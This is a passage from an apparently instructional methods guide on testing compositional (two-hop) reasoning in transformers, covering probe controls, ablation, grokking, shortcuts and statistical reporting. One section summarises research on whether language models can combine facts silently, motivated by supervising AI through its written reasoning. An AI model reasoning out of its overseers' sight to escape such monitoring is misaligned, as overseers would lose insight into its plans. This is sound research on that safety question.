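The first two probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the larger one can memorise nearly everything, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, the usual way to regularise a probe, didn't reliably help, but shrinking the hidden layer and using fewer training examples both did.

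The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make individual words easier to recognise, which helps the probe guess their parts of speech.

In the running example, the bridge value depends on the starting item and the first operation, so the control task should label each of the 200 combinations of these with a random item. "C f3" might get the label T, whatever the second operation is. The experimenter trains the probe on queries with some of the second operations and tests it on queries with the others, so that every combination appears in both sets.

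Suppose the activations identify only the beginning, and the probe is flexible enough to memorise 200 entries. It scores 100% on both the real bridge values and the random labels, so its selectivity is 0. If the activations instead identify only the bridge value, the probe still scores 100% on the real task, but the ten beginnings that lead to M all produce the same activations. On the random labels, the probe can do no better than predict the most common of the ten, which is right about 22% of the time, so its selectivity is about 78 points.

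### Control accuracy depends on the model too

The same probe has a control accuracy of 100% in one case and 22% in the other, so control accuracy can't depend on the probe alone. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found this in practice when they repeated Hewitt and Liang's control on GPT-2 and on a copy with its parameters reset to random values. Resetting the parameters lowered control accuracy from 69.58% to 45.71% for a probe with a hidden layer, and from 48.75% to 35.76% for a linear probe.

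They also tested a prompting method, which adds a trained prefix to the input and has GPT-2 itself produce the tag instead of a separate classifier. Its control accuracy fell from 74.48% to 7.66%. On the original GPT-2, this method had the lowest selectivity of the three, which would make it the least trustworthy. But the results on the reset copy suggest that it learned the least by itself. There it reached only 13.14% on the real parts of speech, barely better than always giving the most common tag, while the probe with a hidden layer reached 47.89%.

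Low selectivity doesn't show that the bridge value is absent, because a flexible probe will score 100% on both tasks if the activations contain both the bridge value and the beginning. The experimenter should also train the same probe on an untrained copy of the model, and use as simple a probe as the task allows.

Other cues need different controls. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) saved activations while language models wrote out their reasoning, and patched them into runs where the same model had to answer immediately. They trained probes to predict which patches would produce the right answer. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position in the reasoning.

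One of their controls gives every position a fixed random label, as Hewitt and Liang did with words. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks the link with the question. They scored probes by the chance of ranking a random success above a random failure, so guessing scores 0.5. For Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes averaged 0.836 across 25 tasks, compared with 0.615 for the first control and 0.552 for the second, so position alone explains little of the result.

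Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, applied a similar idea to tasks in which the correct state changes at every token. Shuffling individual labels would destroy the way each state follows from the last, so Jiang gave each sequence the whole series of labels from another sequence. Probes trained on these labels did no better than guessing from position alone. On bracket depth, for example, they scored about 24%, while probes trained on the correct labels reached 100%.

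Shuffling across sequences doesn't replace Hewitt and Liang's control, because it removes any consistent link between an input and its label and so can't show how easily a probe memorises such links. In the running example, the position is fixed and all bridge values are equally common, so the control that assigns a random label to each beginning is more useful.

### Deleting what the probe found

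Another common test is to delete the information that the probe found and see whether the model's accuracy falls. For a yes-or-no quantity, a linear probe measures the activation h along a single direction w. If w has length 1, the experimenter can remove that direction with

h′ = h − (h · w) w

They then let the model continue from h′. Jiang shows that the size of the resulting fall in accuracy doesn't establish whether the model needs the quantity, because the quantity is usually still there. Many researchers have taken a large fall as evidence that the model needs it and a negligible fall as evidence that it doesn't.

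*Refit the Probe* explains why with an example. Suppose the model stores a value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that direction leaves (0, y). The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read y perfectly from the second copy. If the model uses the first copy, its accuracy collapses, and if it uses the second, its accuracy doesn't change. Neither result shows whether the model could do the task without y.

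Jiang tested this on small four-layer networks of five designs, including transformers, with four seeds each. The tasks were to track whether a string had contained an odd or even number of ones, how deeply brackets were nested, and the result of a series of permutations of three objects. After deleting the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on what was left. Its accuracy was within two percentage points of the original probe's in 58 of the 60 trained networks. On brackets, the transformer's probe accuracy was 100% both before and after the deletion. On odd and even, probe accuracy in a network called Mamba went from 98.7% to 98.8%.

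This happened even though the effects on the models themselves varied widely. Deleting one direction reduced accuracy by close to a third on brackets, but by at most 4.9% on the other two tasks. An experimenter might have concluded that only the bracket models used what the probe had found.

Jiang then deleted one direction after another, training a new probe each time, until the probe was no better than chance or 100 of the 128 directions were gone. As a comparison, Jiang deleted the same number of random directions. The losses below are shares of the accuracy above chance, so a fall from 100% to 60% on a task with two answers counts as 80%. These are the averages for transformers:

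| Task | Directions deleted | New probe's accuracy | Model's loss | Loss with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even | 96 | 65.6% | 94.5% | 0.1% |
| Permutations | 96 | 19.4% | 96.8% | 3.9% |
| Brackets | 100 | 31.4% | 93.2% | 58.6% |

On brackets, deleting so much of the layer is destructive whichever directions are chosen. Deleting only 32 directions separates the probe's directions from random ones much more clearly, with a loss of 82.9% for the probe's and 3.8% for random ones.

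These results reverse the earlier impression that the models hardly used the information on the other two tasks. But those transformer results come from the last layer, where the quantity Jiang deleted was also the model's answer, and we would expect a model to fail after losing nearly all trace of its answer just before the output step. The bracket result, from the first layer, is closer to what we want for a bridge value. In the running example, the experimenter should delete M at the last token before H appears, check with a new probe that M is gone, and compare the resulting loss with the loss from deleting random directions.

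The layer where a probe works best may be the wrong place to test whether the model uses the information the probe finds. When Jiang fine-tuned a larger, pretrained Mamba model on brackets, the probe was 99% accurate in the last layer, but deleting its direction there reduced the model's accuracy by only 0.67%. Four layers earlier, the drop was about 46%. Every layer is therefore worth testing.

### When the score and the activations disagree

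A model can contain the right bridge value and still get the answer wrong. When Ye and colleagues' model was still only memorising, they could read the bridge value with the logit lens in 92.1% of cases for facts that also appeared in its two-step training queries. At that stage, patching almost never produced the predicted answer, and the model got very few new queries right. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) reports that bridge values in large pretrained models were often readable even when the final answer was wrong, though less often than when it was right.

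The opposite case, a high score without a readable bridge value, is harder to interpret. The model may use another method, or it may store the value in a form that the probe can't read. Suppose two activations are each +1 or −1, and the model represents a yes-or-no value by whether they match. If all four combinations are equally common, neither activation predicts the value by itself, and no linear probe can read it reliably. Li, Guo and Andreas describe a model in which a linear probe couldn't tell whether the current permutation was odd or even, although the permutation itself determines this. One of Jiang's Mamba networks still solved the odd-or-even task just as well after a deletion that left a new probe with 51.4% accuracy, close to the 50% expected by chance.

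The form can also depend on the method or the training run. *Hopping Too Late* patched activations into another prompt and had the model generate text from them, which revealed bridge values in early layers where the logit lens didn't place them among the top tokens. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (2026) describes separately trained transformers that stored equivalent structures in almost perpendicular directions. A probe trained on one seed may therefore fail on another, so each model needs its own probe.

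An experimenter can patch a whole activation without knowing how the model stores M. If the answer changes to R and the control patches behave as expected, a failed probe is no reason to doubt that the model uses the bridge value. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) also measures patching accuracy, on models that fail to combine separately learned facts.

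If the patch has no effect, the model may have computed M again at the last token, where it can still see C and f3. Replacing the whole activation at that position wouldn't settle this, because the new activation would also bring in f2 from the other query. Barez and colleagues describe a narrower patch that replaces only the part of the activation along the probe's directions, which could change M while leaving f7 in place. But Jiang points out that earlier research found such partial patches can change the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. If this patch also has no effect, and the model still does well on held-out pairs and isolated facts, the experimenter can say that the model combines the facts, but not that it does so through M.

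## Deciding what a failed check means

A model that fails a test of composition may have learned a shortcut, or its training may have given it no way to learn what the test requires. It is often impossible to tell which from the score alone. Suppose a small transformer learns every training item in the running example but correctly answers only 5% of the test queries that use an isolated fact, meaning a fact that appears in no composed training query. A model that had memorised its training queries would score 5%, but so would a model that combines other facts perfectly and can't use isolated ones.

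The experimenter can narrow down the cause in five steps:

1. Compare the wrong answers with those that each shortcut would give.
2. Ask the model for the atomic facts behind each failed query.
3. Keep training long after the model has learned the training items.
4. Group the failed queries by whether training ever used their facts as a first step or as a second step.
5. On the same data, train a model whose design lets it use any fact at any step.

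If the wrong answers match a shortcut, such as answering H whenever the last token is f7, the model is probably using that shortcut. The other steps are still worth taking, because the model may use the shortcut only for queries it can't answer otherwise.

### Missing facts

A model can't combine facts it hasn't learned. Suppose it has learned a share p of the facts that the test uses as first steps and a share q of those used as second steps. If the gaps are unrelated, perfect composition would give an accuracy of about p × q. A model that has learned 70% of each set could get about 49% of the two-step queries right. The experimenter should compare the score with p × q, not with 100%.

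In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Marti and colleagues (2026) adapted the design of Allen-Zhu and Li's 100,000 made-up biographies, giving each person a friend and an enemy. They trained GPT-2 models from scratch on single facts about everyone and tried nine ways of adding text about one group of people. Most of these included two-step statements, such as when someone's friend was born. The best of the nine raised accuracy on new two-step questions about that group to 83%.

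For the second group, accuracy on two-step questions was 1% or 2% whichever text the researchers added. In the version that worked best for the first group, the model answered 83% of single-fact questions about the second group correctly. Perfect composition would then have given about 69% on two-step questions, so missing facts can't explain a score of 1%. In two other versions, accuracy on single facts about the second group fell to about 40%. Perfect composition would have given only about 15% there, so those two runs are much weaker evidence about composition.

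Having the model write out the bridge value before answering also helps, if it was trained to use that format. A model that succeeds this way but fails when it answers directly has stored the facts and can process the question correctly.

### Too little training

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* trained an eight-layer transformer on a made-up graph of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Training accuracy passed 99% after about 14,000 steps. Up to then, the model had never answered more than 9.2% of new composed queries correctly, even when both facts appeared in other composed queries. Its accuracy on these queries approached 100% after about 50 times as many steps, a late improvement known as "grokking". An experimenter who stopped once the model had fitted the training data would have reported a failure.

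The delay depended on the ratio of composed queries to atomic facts in training. With 18 composed queries per fact, the model reached 96.7% on new queries before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding entities while keeping the ratio fixed made little difference.

The researchers explain this by counting what the model has to store. A model that memorises stores every atomic fact and every composed answer, while one that composes stores each fact at most twice, once in the lower layers for the first step and once in the upper layers for the second. In the running example, with 20 pairs of operations held out, memorising takes 200 + 1,600 = 1,800 entries and composing takes at most 400. Weight decay favours the smaller solution, and stronger weight decay did make the improvement come sooner.

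*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* supports double storage with a different method, measuring how much transformers of various sizes can learn. It also reports that very small models can get stuck memorising on some datasets, even though they would do better by composing. More training may not help such a model, so a larger one is worth trying.

It is hard to know when to stop training. On queries made from isolated facts, the eight-layer transformer had not improved after two million steps, more than 140 times as many as it needed to fit the training data. After that many steps, it is reasonable to look for a cause other than too little training.

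Accuracy may also stay flat while the model changes internally. Ye and colleagues measured how similar a model's activations were when different beginnings led to the same bridge value. In their main experiment, this similarity rose along with accuracy on new queries. In larger models and on three-step queries, the similarity levelled off early, while accuracy improved only gradually. If the activations for M are becoming more alike, it is probably too soon to give up.

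### Facts in an unfamiliar role

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* used isolated facts for both steps. Ye and colleagues tested isolated facts in each step separately, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with an eight-layer transformer in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. In the table, an "ordinary" fact is one that training also uses in composed queries.

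| First fact | Second fact | Result on new queries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | Learned, long after the training data |
| Isolated | Ordinary | Learned later still, and only partly in the second study |
| Ordinary | Isolated | Not learned |
| Isolated | Isolated | Not learned |

Ye and colleagues describe a model that learns in three stages. It first memorises, then combines ordinary facts in new ways, and finally uses an isolated fact as the first step. It never learns to use one as the second step.

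They also tested the second step more precisely by removing every training query that used certain facts as the second step, while keeping queries that used them as the first. The model then failed on new queries that used those facts as the second step, but did as well as before on the other new queries. So the model can know a fact and have practice combining it with other facts, yet be unable to use it in a particular step.

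The first step is easier because the atomic fact and the composed query both begin with "C f3", so learning the fact is enough to produce M in the right place, as it was even in the random-label control. Training on ordinary facts then gradually makes the activations for M similar across the different beginnings that lead to it. Ye and colleagues consider this success illusory because it relies on the shared beginning. That seems too harsh, since a model that gets M from an isolated fact and then applies f7 to it is following the intended rule. But success on the first step is no reason to expect it on the second.

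The transfer also needs enough ordinary facts. It worked when 80% of the facts were ordinary, but not when 50% or 30% were. An experimenter who isolates too many facts may therefore cause the failure.

These results affect how many facts to isolate in the running example. With one isolated fact per operation, only one or two of the 39 or so test queries use isolated facts for both steps. Isolating four per operation leaves 80% of the facts ordinary and gives about 144 test queries. Around 64 have an isolated fact only in the first step, 64 only in the second, and 16 in both. A model that gets most of the first 64 right and almost none of the others has the problem that Ye and colleagues found, but its average score of about 44% wouldn't show it.

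### Why the second step fails

According to *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, training doesn't lead the model to store a fact in its upper layers unless the model needs that fact for a second step. For queries made from isolated facts, the lower layers find the right bridge value, but the upper layers can't look up the next fact because it isn't stored there.

According to Zhang and colleagues, when the model answers the atomic fact "M f7", its lower layers compute H and the upper layers only pass it to the output. The upper layers are therefore not trained to combine a bridge value with f7. To test this, the researchers tried to predict the last layer's activations from those of layer 5 with a linear formula. This worked almost perfectly for atomic facts and noticeably less well for composed queries, where the upper layers still had to combine the bridge value with the second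 relation.

They then trained only the upper layers on isolated facts, presenting each one as a pair of activations instead of as tokens. This substantially improved accuracy on the queries that had failed, even though the training included no new composed queries. The model could apparently already combine facts but lacked access to these particular ones.

An experimenter can also fix the problem by changing the training data. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, the model saw each atomic fact a second time with a meaningless marker in front. In the running example, "M f7" would also appear as "_ M f7", which puts f7 in third place, where it would be in a composed query, and M just before it. The researchers trained a standard eight-layer transformer on 200 entities and 20 relations, and tested it on queries made entirely from isolated facts:

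| Facts shown with the marker | Composed queries in training | Accuracy on isolated facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Near zero |
| All | Yes | Complete success |
| Isolated facts only | Yes | Failure |
| All ordinary facts and some isolated ones | Yes | Partial success |
| All | No | Failure, even on new queries with ordinary facts |

The third row is the most informative because it shows that putting the isolated facts in the right position was not enough by itself. The researchers suggest that the ordinary facts link the new format to the composed queries, and that the same link can then work for the isolated facts.

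This makes Karmim and colleagues' conclusion look too broad. They argue that a model has to see the people in question in two-step text during training, but none of their nine formats used a marker like this one. On the smaller graph, the model could use facts that had never appeared in a composed query perfectly well once they appeared in the right position during training. It's not clear how far the fix extends. On the larger graph of 2,000 entities and 200 relations, the model was still improving when training ended, and showing only some of the isolated facts with the marker failed completely.

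### Designs that reach every fact

A standard transformer has separate weights in each layer, so the lower layers may contain a fact that the upper layers lack. Sharing weights across layers removes this difference, and Kohli and colleagues tested this with recurrent-depth transformers that reused a block of four layers. Their graph had 2,000 entities and 200 relations, and 5% of its 40,000 atomic facts were isolated. Training also included 273,600 composed queries.

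When the block runs only once, the model is an ordinary four-layer transformer, and it failed on isolated facts. It learned them after about 7,000 passes through the data when the block ran twice, and after about 2,000 when it ran four times. A standard eight-layer transformer does as much computation as the four-layer block run twice, but it never got above zero on these facts, so the extra computation doesn't explain the improvement. The eight-layer model could find the bridge value for isolated facts but couldn't complete the second step.

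The small leak calculated earlier for this graph can't explain the difference, because every model had it and the standard ones still scored zero.

The order of learning matters here too. The model with shared weights began to use isolated facts only after it had become almost perfect on new combinations of ordinary ones. An experimenter could easily stop training between these two stages and conclude that sharing weights doesn't help.

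Zhang and colleagues got a similar result by giving the top four layers of their model the same weights as the bottom four, which made it succeed on all four kinds of query.

A standard transformer can also use isolated facts if the task doesn't require a lookup that depends on the result of another. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* includes a task in which the model compares two entities, for example by age. There were 1,000 entities with 20 attributes each, and 10% of the facts were isolated. The model eventually learned to compare entities using isolated facts. It looked up both values at the same time in its lower layers, so it didn't need a second copy of a fact in its upper layers.

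For the running example, a model with shared weights is a useful control. If it passes on the same data, the data contain enough information to learn the task, and the standard model's failure is specific to its design or training. If it also fails, the experimenter should recheck the data and the amount of training before drawing conclusions about either model.

### Teaching the model that an answer is also an input

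Even when a fact is in the right layer, the model may fail to use the bridge value to look it up. Training on "C f3" teaches the model to output M, and training on "M f7" teaches it to take M as input, but these two items don't require it to represent M the same way in both cases.

*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* studies this problem without any composed queries in training. The researchers patched the activation for a bridge value into a query where that value would normally appear as an input token, and the model couldn't produce the right answer. They then added "identity" items to the training data, in which the input and the answer are the same bridge value, and the models began to answer two-step queries. When the researchers kept only some of the identity items, accuracy closely followed the share kept.

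An experimenter might take this as proof that the models had learned to chain facts. But the same training also worked on a very simple model with no second step in which to look anything up. This model adds up a score from each token in the query:

score(answer) = W(start, answer) + W(relation 1, answer) + W(relation 2, answer)

W contains one learned number for each pair of an input token and an answer. Suppose the start is a, the bridge value is b and the final answer is c. The model learns to link a with b from the first fact, and b with both b and c from the identity item and the second fact. Training favours solutions that reuse one pattern for several tokens, for the same reason as in Huang and colleagues' one-layer model, so a also becomes linked with c. The relations mainly determine whether the model should answer with a bridge value or a final answer. The model can then go straight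 from a to c.

This shortcut works well only on simple tasks. The researchers used one second relation and one to nine first relations. Accuracy was nearly perfect with one first relation and fell steadily as they added more. GPT-2 and three more modern designs declined in much the same way as the additive model, so the researchers infer that the transformers were using the same direct link. The scores GPT-2 gave to possible answers followed a similar pattern, which supports this inference but doesn't prove it. GPT-2 models with small starting weights declined less and represented the bridge value more consistently across layers, so they may have been closer to real composition.

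*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* tried identity items on its harder task, in which any of 20 relations could occur at either step. Accuracy was zero when training included no composed queries. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but we would expect this result if the identity items had only created a direct link.

In the running example, the additive model would be easy to detect because it ignores the order of the operations. Its maximum accuracy is therefore as low as that of the guesser that only counts tokens. So identity items are a reasonable way to fix a mismatch between input and answer tokens, provided the experimenter repeats the shortcut checks afterwards.

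### A failure in large language models

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested whether large language models could combine two facts without writing down the intermediate step. They wanted to know because people hope to supervise AI systems by reading their written reasoning. If a model can't combine even two facts without writing out the step between them, it probably can't work out a complicated harmful plan that way either.

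The researchers invented 693 sets of three names, each naming a person, their spouse and the spouse's city of birth. For example, Russ is married to Hay, Hay was born in a city called Showing, and the two-step question is where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 of the sets, the training data included the two single facts and the two-step question, with and without written reasoning. For the other 243, it included only the single facts, and the researchers kept the two-step questions for the test.

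They wrote each question and answer in 30 ways to help the models learn the facts and not just the wording. This gave 450 × 4 × 30 + 243 × 2 × 30 = 68,580 training items. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o.

The models learned the single facts and could usually answer the test questions when they wrote out their reasoning. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance.

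A model might still have learned something, such as making the correct city slightly more likely without making it the top answer. To check this, the researchers compared the loss on the correct answers with the loss on the same answers shuffled among the questions. The loss is lower when a model gives an answer a higher probability. For Llama and Qwen, the only two models where the researchers could measure this, the two losses were almost identical throughout training, so there was no sign of partial success.

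The researchers tried two ways of helping Llama, and neither made it succeed. In one, they trained the first facts into layers 0–12 and the second facts into layers 12–24, so that the model could look them up in the right order. If order had been the only problem, they would have expected about 50% accuracy even without this placement, because randomly placed facts would be in the right order about half the time. In the other, they directly rewarded the model for representing the spouse's name partway through the question. It learned to do so on the training questions but not on the test questions.

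The first method failed even though it placed the second facts in the upper layers, where *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* found them missing. Storing a fact there is apparently not enough. Balesni and colleagues suspect that the form in which a model produces "Hay" as an answer is unsuitable for looking up facts about Hay. This fits the identity experiments and the result that isolated facts with a marker helped only when ordinary facts had the same format.

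### Success with one familiar fact

The same models did better in other conditions. Balesni and colleagues got accuracy above zero from Llama when both facts were in the same training document, or in the prompt along with facts about ten other couples. The same-document result is weak evidence of reasoning, because the model could have learned a direct link between Russ and the city. The researchers point out that training in this condition makes the first name predictive of the city, and if the document mentions only one city, the direct link always gives the right answer.

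Their strongest positive result came when Llama had to combine a new fact with one it had already learned. They made 17 datasets of about 20 facts each, linking invented people to real things, such as a favourite programming language. They then asked questions such as who created that person's favourite language. The fine-tuning data never mentioned the creator, so the model had to use what it had learned before fine-tuning.

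Llama correctly recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones, so perfect composition would have given roughly 64% accuracy. It got about 20% without writing out any steps, and its loss was clearly lower than for random answers. In some datasets the names might have helped. For example, a person called Nadia Hassan-Virtanen was born in Finland, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname. But a surname doesn't help to guess someone's favourite programming language.

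Balesni and colleagues were surprised by this success and leave the explanation open, but the small-transformer experiments suggest one. The new fact was always the first step, and Ye and colleagues' model could use isolated facts as first steps. The old fact had probably appeared as a second step many times in Llama's original training. In the fully invented version, the second fact was also new, and training had never used it as a second step. An experimenter could test this explanation by making the second fact new and the first one familiar.

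The training data may also have done little to favour composing over memorising. The 450 complete sets contained 900 single facts and 450 two-step answers. Memorising them takes 900 + 450 = 1,350 entries. Composing takes roughly the same number, because the model must store the 900 facts plus a second copy of the 450 that serve as second steps. Balesni and colleagues mention the low ratio of two-step answers to single facts as a possible cause of the failure.

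They warn researchers about two opposite mistakes. A "spurious success" is a right answer that looks like reasoning but comes from memory or a shortcut. For example, a model may answer a two-step question about real people because the answer, or both facts together, appeared in its training text. A "spurious failure" occurs when an artificial set-up prevents a model from showing an ability it has in other conditions. If they had stopped after testing fully invented facts, they might have concluded that language models can't combine facts silently, and overestimated how safe it is to rely on reading a model's written reasoning.

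For toy tasks, most of the checks in earlier sections guard against spurious successes. Making a test stricter, as using isolated facts does, can increase the risk of a spurious failure. It therefore helps to include an easier condition in which a model that composes should succeed, such as held-out pairs made from ordinary facts.

### Retraining after finding a shortcut

Once an experimenter has confirmed that a model uses a shortcut, the best response is usually to change the data so that the shortcut no longer works and train a new model from random weights. Continuing to train the old model on the corrected data may take less compute, but the shortcut can affect what the model learns next.

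Redman and colleagues studied this by training BERT and ALBERT on a version of the LEGO task, one part after another. Each part used a different subset of the moves that rotate or flip a triangle, and the full task mixed all the parts. For their main comparison, they used small versions of both models, with six layers and one attention head per layer. They trained these on chains of four variables and tested them on the fifth variable of a longer chain.

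When ALBERT learned the parts separately, it scored about 35% on the full task, a little above chance. Mixing in some examples from earlier parts raised this to nearly 60%, compared with 85% when ALBERT trained on the full task from the start. The old examples had stopped the models from forgetting but hadn't taught them to combine the parts.

The researchers then made each new stage combine its moves with those of the earlier stages, so that the last stage was the full task. ALBERT now did about as well as if it had trained on the full task from the start. BERT still did worse than a BERT model that had started on the full task, even though both had trained on it by the end, so the earlier stages appear to have done lasting harm.

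Redman and colleagues conclude that a shortcut had become entrenched in BERT, and its attention patterns fit this account. In ALBERT, each clause mostly attended to the one before it, as we would expect from a model that follows the chain. BERT's later layers concentrated attention on a single token in the first clause, and continued to do so when the model moved on to another part of the task. But attention patterns don't show which information a model uses, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't established the cause. It's also possible that BERT had become worse at learning in general.

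Such a loss is common in neural networks. *Same accuracy, twice as fast* (2025) reports that continuing to train an old model was slower and gave lower accuracy than starting again. Shrinking the old model's weights and adding some random noise made it do better than a new one. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) found that restarting the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update, almost closed the gap left by early training on poor data. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) also recommends raising the learning rate again. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that making GPT-style transformers larger delays the problem but is unlikely to prevent it.

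These methods are useful when training a new model would take a lot of compute. But a toy model is quick to retrain, and none of the four studies tested whether the methods remove a shortcut on a compositional task. Retraining from scratch also makes the result easier to interpret, because the new model was never trained on the data that rewarded the shortcut.

Before retraining, the experimenter should recalculate what every shortcut on the list would score on the new data, since removing one shortcut can create another. They should also train new models on the old data, with the same seeds used for the corrected data. Otherwise, an improvement might come from lucky starting weights. If the models trained on the old data keep using the shortcut and those trained on the corrected data pass the test, the change in the data is the likely reason. If both groups still fail, the experimenter should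 recheck the facts, their roles and the length of training, because the shortcut may never have been the main obstacle.

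## Reporting the checks

A score of 93% on "held-out queries" means little unless the reader knows which queries the experimenter held out and what each shortcut would score on them.

### What to include

A report on the running example should contain:

- the code that generates the data, along with the ten permutations themselves
- the level of the split (single queries, whole pairs or isolated facts) and the exact list of held-out items
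- every shortcut the experimenter considered, with the score it would get on each test
- results for every surface form and every control, including the dull ones
- the score of every training run, and which random choices the seed controls
- the checks that failed, and the checks the experimenter planned but dropped, with the reasons

The shortcut scores are more convincing if the experimenter writes them down before training, because afterwards it is tempting to pick a baseline that the model beats.

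Failed checks are the easiest item to leave out, but reporting them can save other people a lot of time. Kohli and colleagues devoted an appendix to their misleading 80-step result, so readers who build a similar graph know what to look for. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) are also open about weak results. They studied when a language model's output matrix reorganises during training, and their appendix matches each control to the confound it addresses. They found a distinct early period of change in three models. In a fourth, the change did not stand out from chance: the p-value was 0.12, meaning that a result at least this strong would occur about 12% of the time if there were no real effect. They also state that they trained each small comparison model only once.

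### How precise is a score on 400 queries?

The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from the score on an unlimited supply of similar queries. If a model gets a share p of n independent queries right, then

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 5% accuracy on 400 queries, the binomial standard error is about 1.1 points. But the 400 queries come from only 20 held-out pairs, and a model that has trouble with "f3 f7" will probably get many of that pair's 20 queries wrong.

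Suppose a model gets every query right for 12 of the pairs and every query wrong for the other 8. Its score is 60%, and the formula gives a standard error of 2.4 points, for a 95% interval of roughly 55% to 65%. This interval is far too narrow, because the result is in effect 12 successes in 20 trials. The experimenter should instead score each pair separately, take the standard deviation of the 20 pair scores (about 50 points here) and divide it by √20. The standard error is then 11 points, and the 95% interval is about 36% to 84%.

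Survey statisticians describe this loss of precision with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of queries per pair, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two queries from the same pair. Dividing 400 by the design effect gives the number of independent queries that would be equally informative.

| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent queries | Standard error at 60% |
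|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 400 | 2.4 points |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 138 | 4.2 points |
| 0.74 | 15.1 | 27 | 9.5 points |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 11 points |

Qiu (2026) measured the value 0.74 in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, for school maths problems generated from the same template. When 100 problems came from 20 templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 69% of the time, and with 10 templates this fell to 51%. Resampling whole templates instead of single problems raised these figures to 93% and 85%. So 20 pairs may be just about enough for this method, although *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum.

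Surface forms make the problem worse. With four familiar forms of each token, the 400 queries become 25,600 strings, and the simple formula gives a standard error of 0.14 points at 5%, even though the extra strings test no new pairs. Even 20 overstates the number of independent tests, since each operation occurs in four of the held-out pairs and one badly learned operation could cause errors in all four. Printing the 20 pair scores lets a reader spot this. An experimenter with enough compute for five training runs could also hold out a different 20 pairs in each, which would test all 100.

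The formula is also unreliable when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. If a model gets everything right, the standard error is zero, which would imply certainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval for simple cases like this and Bayesian methods for grouped questions. If we count each pair as one success or failure, the 95% Wilson interval for 20 out of 20 runs from 84% to 100%.

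### Why every seed belongs in the report

These intervals describe one trained model, and testing it on more queries won't show what the same training would have produced with another seed. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) therefore treats training seeds, not test questions, as the units of replication. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same fine-tuning with different seeds and found that the variance between runs was about twice the variance from sampling test questions.

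Seeds can also change the kind of behaviour a model shows. Kohli and colleagues trained a recurrent-depth model with five seeds, then ran its block of layers more times than in training to see whether this helped with longer chains. The extra passes neither helped nor harmed one model. A second solved longer chains, and the other three improved to varying degrees but got worse if the block ran too many times. These five models used an ordinary initialisation. Their main experiments used a different one and gave more consistent results.

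Redman and colleagues trained full-size BERT models with four different seeds on the parts of the LEGO task in sequence. One of the four models failed to learn the later parts, so an average over all four would not accurately describe any of them.

Even five seeds may not be enough to find out what a training method can do. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained a small transformer 278 times on statements about the positions of cities. They then fine-tuned each copy to calculate angles between cities, using either four cities in the Americas or four from the rest of the world. On new questions that mixed the two groups, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, although the final pretraining losses were all within 5% of each other. Only 15 of the 278 models reached 30%, so an experimenter who trained just five would have had a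 76% chance of getting none that did. Accuracy on new questions of the kind used in training poorly predicted which models would generalise.

A single seed can create a pattern as well as hide one. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), accuracy seemed to level off and then jump as supervision increased, but the plateau disappeared when the researchers averaged over three seeds. Two of their 24 runs failed to learn, and they kept both in the table, marked. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) reports three runs that scored 30.3, 16.2 and 17.1. The first would have looked like a big improvement by itself, but the average was no better than the comparison method's.

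The report should also specify what the seed changes. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) states that its seed changed the starting weights but not the order of the training data, so the reported spread is probably too small. In the running example, every seed uses the same ten permutations, so only new permutations can show whether those ten made the task unusually easy.

### Exact tests with few runs

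Suppose three models trained on real labels all score higher than three trained on random labels. If the labels made no difference, any three of the six scores would be equally likely to come from the models trained on real labels. There are 20 ways to choose three scores from six, and only one picks the three highest, so the one-sided p-value is 1/20, the lowest possible with three runs in each group.

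| Comparison | Possible arrangements | Lowest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Three runs against three | 20 | 0.05 |
| Five runs against five | 252 | 0.004 |
| Three matched pairs of runs | 8 | 0.125 |
| Five matched pairs of runs | 32 | 0.031 |
| One real run against 20 random labellings | 21 | 0.048 |

Both runs in a matched pair use the same seed and split. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) recommends matching because it removes some noise, but the test can then swap labels only within each pair, which leaves fewer arrangements. The paper advises expecting no significant result with three seeds and a difference of one or two points.

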